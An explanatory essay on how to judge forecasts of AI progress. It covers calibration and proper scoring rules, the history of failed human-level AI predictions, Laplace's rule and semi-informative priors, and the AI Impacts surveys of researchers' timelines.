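# How well people predict AI progress, and how to update when skeptics disagree

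## Calibration, scoring and what a track record can show

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or what will follow once they can. Researchers, company leaders, amateur forecasters and critics of the industry all publish such estimates, and they differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models built on computing trends put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers had a median of 2047. People in the field call a person's probability distribution over such dates a timeline.

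Anna and Ben both follow AI closely. Anna gives a 60% chance that an AI system will pass some stated milestone by the end of 2028, and Ben gives 10%. Ben is the skeptic, meaning an informed person who expects slower progress than the other. A third person has to act on these forecasts and must decide what to believe without time to repeat their reading. Averaging the forecasts gives 35%, but that assumes Anna and Ben are equally reliable.

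The third person would learn little about who forecasts better by waiting for 2028. If the milestone arrives, Anna will have given that outcome six times the probability Ben did. If it does not, Ben will have given that outcome 2.25 times the probability Anna did (90% against 40%). Events with a 10% chance do happen, so a single miss doesn't show that a forecast was unreasonable. The third person needs a record of many earlier forecasts and a way to grade it.

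### Calibration and discrimination

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome of a question. The question is resolved once its outcome is known, and anyone can then score the forecast. Its wording must specify in advance what counts as a yes, and by when. "AI will transform programming" is too vague to resolve, unlike "an AI system will score above 90% on this test before 1 January 2028".

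Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other, as three invented records show. All three cover the same 100 events, 50 of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and outcomes | Calibration | Discrimination |
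|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% on all 100 questions; 50 happen | perfect | none |
| Timid | 60% on 50 questions, all of which happen; 40% on the other 50, none of which happen | poor | perfect |
| Sharp | 90% on 50 questions, 45 of which happen; 10% on the other 50, 5 of which happen | perfect | good |

Constant's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless as advice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the five wins. Front-runners therefore won 20% of the time where the forecast said 10%, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated, but the forecast is much better because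 it gave the eventual pope a 10% chance instead of 1%.

In real people, too, calibration can change separately from the ability to tell cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. At the start they were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half their answers were either at most 10% or at least 90%. One group then practised with an AI model that gave cautious probabilities, and mostly learned to give less extreme answers. The group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but its ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than would be expected from the other groups.

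If an expert, Anna, makes 90% forecasts that consistently come true 70% of the time, a listener can read her 90% as 70% and still benefit from her knowledge. This correction can't help with a forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### The Brier score and the log score

Two formulas each combine calibration and discrimination into a single number. Let p be the probability given to "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

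Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log(probability given to what happened)

The Brier score and the log score are both averaged over questions, and lower is better for both when the logarithm has a minus sign in front of it. Some platforms drop the minus sign or measure against a baseline, so that higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the log score respectively.

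Each is a "strictly proper" score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating an honest belief. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Counting how often someone was "on the right side of 50%" lacks this property, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

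Suppose Anna and Ben have answered the same ten earlier questions and expected the same outcome on each. Anna gave that outcome 99% every time, and Ben gave it 80%. They were right on nine questions and wrong on the tenth. Their scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| | Anna, Brier | Ben, Brier | Anna, log | Ben, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine correct calls | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
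| The miss | 0.9801 | 0.64 | 4.605 | 1.609 |
| Average over ten | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0.362 |

Anna wins narrowly on the Brier score and loses clearly on the log score. The log score adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the ten probabilities. Anna gave the whole run of results a probability of about 0.9%, and Ben gave it about 2.7%. If she had said 100% each time, her Brier score would have been 0.100, level with Ben's, but her log score would have been infinite, a property that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Anyone claiming that one person "beat" another therefore needs to name the score they used.

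In its usual form, the Brier score also splits into calibration error, minus a term for discrimination (called resolution), plus b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Constant gets 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, Timid 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16, and Sharp 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that a similar split holds for strictly proper scores in general, including on questions with more than two outcomes.

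Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because the last term, b(1 − b), depends on the base rate, b. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, known as the reference class. A forecaster who knows only the base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 on questions that behave like coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Someone who answers "5%" to every dramatic claim about next year's AI can therefore get a low average score without any special insight, if few of the claims come true.

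### Ranges and their coverage

Many AI questions ask for a quantity or a date, and forecasters answer with a range, often a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. Coverage can be checked by counting how many intervals contain the true value. For a calibrated forecaster, about 18 out of 20 should, and the count will be 15 or lower only about 4% of the time. The check is weaker at ruling out overconfidence, because a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time will still get 16 or more out of 20 in about 24% of cases.

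A forecaster can easily fake 90% coverage by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) calls the narrowness of forecasts "sharpness" and treats it as a virtue only when the forecasts are also calibrated.

A fuller check is to find where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied this test to a tournament in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved. The pooled forecasts showed no bias because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks on which AI systems are scored) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number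 of research papers.

Prieto also found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, values between the 10th and the 50th should be four times as common as values below the 10th. The optimistic forecasts therefore missed by far more than their stated uncertainty implied.

### How many questions it takes

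Suppose two people both say 90% on every question, but the events happen 90% of the time for the calibrated person and 80% of the time for the overconfident one. A judge who doesn't know which person is which rates anyone with fewer than 15% misses as calibrated. If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the judge's error rates.

| Questions | Misses allowed | Calibrated forecaster fails | Overconfident forecaster passes |
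|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 2 | 32% | 21% |
| 50 | 7 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 14 | 7% | 8% |

With ten questions, the judge does hardly better than guessing. A hundred make the judgment fairly reliable, but all hundred must be forecasts at the 90% level. If the overconfidence is milder, so that 85% of the overconfident person's events happen instead of 80%, the judge needs roughly three and a half times as many questions for the same error rates.

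Comparing two forecasters who use the whole scale is no easier. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Metaculus researcher Bosse compared a simulated perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others whose probabilities contained random error. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of runs.

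Experience from forecasting tournaments is consistent with the arithmetic. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The first came from the Good Judgment Project. A participant recalls in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it took nine months of formal forecasting to build a sufficient record, and estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses. Few people who make public predictions about AI have made close to that many with a probability attached.

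### Why AI questions count for less than their number

The table above is based on the assumption that the questions are independent, but AI questions often are not. One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science within the same few months, and a forecaster who did not anticipate the method will then be wrong about all three.

There is a standard correction. Suppose each of n forecasts has the same chance of success, and every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ. Correlation makes the number of successes more variable, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because every pair of questions now adds a shared component to the variance. Dividing by that factor gives the effective number of questions:

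effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the formula for repeated answers from a language model, and the same algebra applies to forecasts. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, twenty questions count as about seven independent ones, and a hundred count as about nine. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, here ten, however many questions the forecaster answers. Even this modest correlation puts a record of 100 questions near the top row of the table.

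Models that score well on one AI benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores among leading models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicts most scores well from one capability number per model, with exceptions such as a family of models strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because they describe differences between models, while ρ concerns the outcomes of forecasts. If a forecaster foresaw the general rise in scores, their remaining errors would be much less correlated. Still, the percentages suggest that ten questions about ten benchmarks are far from ten independent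 tests of foresight.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% (or 80%). According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Someone who had projected the older trend would have underestimated progress on many questions because of this one change in pace.

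When questions are correlated, forecasters can also improve their chance of a top score by gambling. Suppose twenty questions all depend on whether one training method works, and the odds are even. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who says 95% on every question gets 0.0025 if the method works and 0.9025 if it fails. The gambler's expected score is far worse, at 0.45, but the gambler has an even chance of finishing well ahead of the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with questions that depend on an American presidential election, and quote the winner of a 2022 contest who deliberately chose his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. Many of the people who became known for being right about AI, whether they expected a boom or a stall, may have made one large bet.

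A track record is stronger evidence when its questions cover many subjects, because their outcomes are less likely to be related. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of forecasting by AI systems, treats its questions as independent. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in its results, but suggests that the range of fields covered reduces the problem somewhat. A record made up only of AI questions has less of this protection. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different dates. By that standard, being right about AI in 2019, 2022 and 2025 is stronger evidence than fifty correct answers from a single year.

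### From nearer questions to AGI

The questions that can be scored also differ from the ones people care about. A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models as scores rise. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which so many models scored in the high 80s that the test barely separated them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that high scores may partly reflect test material in the training data, so a forecaster can predict a score correctly but misjudge the ability it is meant to measure. Time horizons are closer to real work but imprecise. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. If a forecasting question depends on whether a model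 passes an exact horizon, measurement noise may decide the answer.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is at the far end and broadly means AI that matches people at most or all mental work. Sarma and colleagues compare several rival definitions. Their own requires systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires AI that equals the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and by that measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, which must be as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, rather than by comparison with people. Forecasts may also refer to when a capability first exists, when it is widely used or when it affects the economy, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an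 economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

Even if forecasters agreed on one definition of AGI, a count of failed predictions to date would include only people who expected it too early. Those who predicted AGI by a date now past were wrong, but it is too soon to tell whether a forecast of 2028 is right or a forecast of 2060 is too late.

For this reason, accuracy on nearer questions has to stand in for accuracy about AGI, though it may not be a reliable substitute. Sarma and colleagues caution that a person may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also caution that nobody has an empirical basis for weighing an AI researcher's knowledge of the field against a superforecaster's skill with probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one attempt to find a link between near and distant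 forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes.

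## Past AI predictions as a base rate

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Skeptics use this history as a base rate and argue that because earlier experts promised human-level AI within a generation and were wrong, today's experts are probably wrong too. The strength of this argument depends partly on who the earlier experts were, because the predictions people still quote are not a typical sample.

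### The famous predictions

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, traced the best-known early forecasts to their original sources. Most come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, and the mathematician I. J. Good. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a later forecast in *Mind Children* (1988).

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
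|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do any job a person can | 1980 | Wrong |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will set off explosive scientific progress in 1978 | 1978 | Wrong |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect is "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Did not happen |
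| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Wrong |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | A machine will have average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973–78 | Wrong, but Minsky denied saying it |
| 1988 | Moravec | Machines will match humans within forty years | 2028 | Not yet due |

People often date Simon's second prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem-solving and service, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The 1970 remark comes from an article that contained factual errors. It gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described Shakey, a robot that could hardly get down a straight corridor, as fit to explore the moon for months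 without instructions. Minsky's 1967 sentence is genuine, though, and optimistic enough to support the skeptic's argument.

Good's 1965 forecast was only a probability, so the miss alone is weak evidence against it. The change in Good's dates is stronger evidence. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and by 1970 the guess was about 1994, so the expected date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight years.

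Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of computing. Moravec (1998) recalls that in earlier versions of the argument he predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years. In the 1988 version, he predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes a further revision, in which a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power by about 2030. These forecasts combine a claim about hardware prices with a claim that machines will become humanlike once the hardware is cheap enough, and the second claim could be wrong even if the first is right.

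### Experts who are seldom quoted

Many of Simon's and Minsky's contemporaries expected slower progress. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky thought an IBM 704 computer with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait for this and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer.

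The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives Michie's figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts.) The first two periods had ended by 2022, so more than half of these researchers were also too early. The remaining group, about two in five, were not too early, but they are rarely quoted.

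Experts also did not keep promising AI in twenty years throughout the decades that followed. In the collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992. He concludes that the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow tasks. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, the organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% answered more than 50 years and 41% answered never.

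### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to count past AI predictions instead of relying on anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave one with 50% probability. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

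The predicted dates varied widely, often differing by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) gave. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

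The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that had been read as identifying experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by profession.

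| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI specifically | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, but the table can't show whether that's because AGI researchers know more or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

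The sample has other faults. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and survey results that the original collectors had entered as individual forecasts. Of the 65 predictions in the version Muehlhauser used, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collectors also tended to record claims that AI would arrive before some date and ignore claims that it would arrive after one. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases make the median date less than a decade too early.

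AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that forecasts made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future. This is the skeptic's best evidence in the dataset, because it suggests that forecasters were not learning much from events. But predicting the same distance year after year can be reasonable. Someone who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will give even odds that it arrives within twenty years, and will repeat that forecast every year until it does.

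### What a run of failures supports

Whether AGI arrives in 2035 or in 2200, every prediction that it would arrive by 2026 will have failed. Counting the failed predictions therefore adds no evidence beyond the fact that AGI has not arrived yet. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions, but because all 15 failed for this same reason, they amount to roughly one independent observation.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably share the flaws of the 15 failed ones, because the two sets looked alike. AI Impacts points out a selection effect in this comparison. A prediction made in 2000 could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date was at most twelve years away, so short forecasts are overrepresented among the failures. If the failures still resemble the whole set, the later predictions must be distributed differently from the earlier ones.

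Several distinguished researchers made confident predictions about AI that were wrong, so a distinguished researcher's confidence is weak evidence. But if experts say "twenty years" about as often when AI is distant as when it is near, a listener should keep the probability they had before, rather than conclude that AI will not arrive in twenty years.

Conditions have also changed since the 1960s. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that Minsky had in mind. The early forecasts have little relevance to the present if they failed because computers were too small, but they may have more if they failed because researchers misunderstood intelligence, since researchers could still be misunderstanding it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that they did misunderstand it, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct, for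 roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was criticizing the hand-written rules of the period, so his critique doesn't automatically apply to systems that learn from data.

A skeptic can reply that conditions had changed in the 1980s too. Expert systems were in commercial use, and by 1986 one was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, but general intelligence did not follow. *Fortune* had warned in 1982 of the "first-step fallacy", in which people mistake a simple program that works for the beginning of real machine intelligence. Better inputs are a reason to give the old failures less weight, but they may still not be enough to produce general intelligence.

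### Laplace's rule

If failed predictions add nothing to the fact that AGI has not arrived, the base rate should come from that fact alone. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Treat each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and begin by regarding every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

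1 / (n + 2)

The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gives about 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For ten years, multiply the chances of continued failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves a 12% chance of success within ten years. The chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in about 2097.

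In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an Open Philanthropy report, Davidson (2021) shows that this calculation starts from an implausible belief. Anyone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is more optimistic than anything Simon or Minsky predicted. The rule doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. Its early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as a trial. Counting months instead raises the chance for the first ten years from 91% to 99%. The forecast from today is 12% for the next ten years with either unit, but it still depends on the same implausible starting belief.

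### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and makes four choices explicit: the chance of success on the first trial, how fast failures should lower that chance, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there is still one imaginary success, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

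m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table applies the formula to 70 years of failure.

| First-year chance, as seen in 1956 | Implied chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.9% |

To choose among these rows, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The first is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and estimates a chance of about 1/300 after allowing for the failures missing from such a list. The second is developments that transformed work and society, which are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130. The third is notable mathematical conjectures, which have had roughly a 1/170 chance of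 being solved in a given year. Davidson considers this class the least relevant, despite its better data. Davidson uses the fourth, other transformative technologies now under development, as a check. If the method implied that several of them would arrive every decade, its probabilities would be too high. Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

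Calendar years may also be the wrong unit to count, since a year of AI research now involves far more people and machines than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tries counting a trial for each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or for each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Publications on AI had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research effort as a whole, so counting research effort puts more trials into each recent year. Computing power had grown faster still, and its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020.

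These are Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column combines a high first-trial chance with a count that starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

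The bottom row involves more guesswork than the others. It is based partly on estimates of the computation performed by brains and by evolution, which are also the basis of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. This estimate combines the three kinds of trial and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

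The exercise weakens the argument that past failure alone makes AGI unlikely soon. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of AGI per year should have lowered it only to 1/370 after 70 years of failure, because that much failure is unsurprising for a project expected to take centuries. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be reasonable, but it needs support beyond the record of past failure.

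A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the model, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. Davidson agrees that research is not a series of identical trials. Davidson also simulated a project with several steps that must be completed in order. Its yearly chance of success was much lower than the simpler model's at first, but came within a factor of two after about 50 years. The two models come this close only if nobody knows how many steps remain.

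The calculation deliberately leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. A forecaster has to add that evidence afterwards, and the base rate determines how strong it must be to reach a given probability. To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50%, the evidence must be about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. To get from 1% to 50%, it must be 99 times as likely.

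### Choosing the reference class

Skeptics and their opponents often accept the same facts but disagree about which past cases resemble the present. One possible base rate is the success rate of all long-range technology forecasts, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasts of at least ten years and found it difficult to learn much from them, in part because many were too vague to judge. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reports similar trouble with the records of famous futurists.

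Skeptics tend to prefer AI winters as a base rate, meaning the periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed after a boom. If the booms of the 1960s and the 1980s both count as failures, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the next boom will disappoint too. If the 1980s boom doesn't count, because few people then were promising human-level AI, the chance is 67%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and historians disagree on the dates. Some date the start of the first winter to 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Even if the next boom disappoints, AGI could still arrive a decade or two later.

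People who expect fast progress usually choose trends within deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind current AI) as their reference class. This class has far more data, and simple extrapolation has often done well in it. But the data cover benchmark scores, time horizons and computing power, not the arrival of AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning more work and money, from progress that requires a new insight. Trends are a good guide to grind. Extending a trend to AGI also requires showing that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions based on computing power often skipped that step.

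This could explain most of the gap between Anna's 60% and Ben's 10%. Suppose both agree that the long history of AI implies a 5% chance for their milestone and that recent trends imply 65%. Anna reaches 60% by giving the trends about nine-tenths of the weight, and Ben reaches 10% by giving them about a twelfth. Refining the 5% or the 65% would hardly bring their forecasts closer. They would do better to argue about whether the milestone needs an insight that nobody has had yet.

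## Surveys of AI researchers

Most early predictions came from people who chose to make them, but a survey can also reach researchers who would never have published one. The longest-running large series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

An earlier survey shows that forecasts depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups with some connection to AI, and 170 of 549 people replied. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person was 2040. But 72 of the replies came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, and believing it can be built is a reason to attend. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median was 2050.

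### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoids hand-picking respondents by writing to people who have recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has also used three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

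| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns come from two versions of the question about human-level AI. The "tasks" version asks when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. The "occupations" version asks when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

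The 2016 survey's definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which refers to "most professions" and a "typical human". The gap between their estimate of 2040 and the 2016 survey's estimate of 2061 therefore doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half receive three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. (For the tasks question the last period is 40 years, because of a mistake in the first survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

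Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average the curves' probabilities for each future year, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. This is not the middle respondent's date, though people often call it the median. If one respondent were sure AI would arrive within ten years and two were sure it never would, the average would never rise above 33%, so there would be no 50% date.

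Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found a similar effect. With this method, the chance of automating all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because respondents who think it will take many centuries, or will never happen, lower the average.

The fitted curves also distort some answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't fit three answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that the combined result hardly changed, so this distortion matters less than the choice of average.

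A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions and looked at the chance of full automation by 2048, which ranged from 1% to 60% among the middle half of respondents. The gap between Anna's 60% and Ben's 10% would fit inside that range.

Grace and colleagues found that neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. But respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

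### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and 2022 the tasks date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2019 follow-up, researchers who had answered the 2016 survey moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the larger pool doesn't explain the change. In the 2024 survey, the date was another five years earlier. Over the whole series, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

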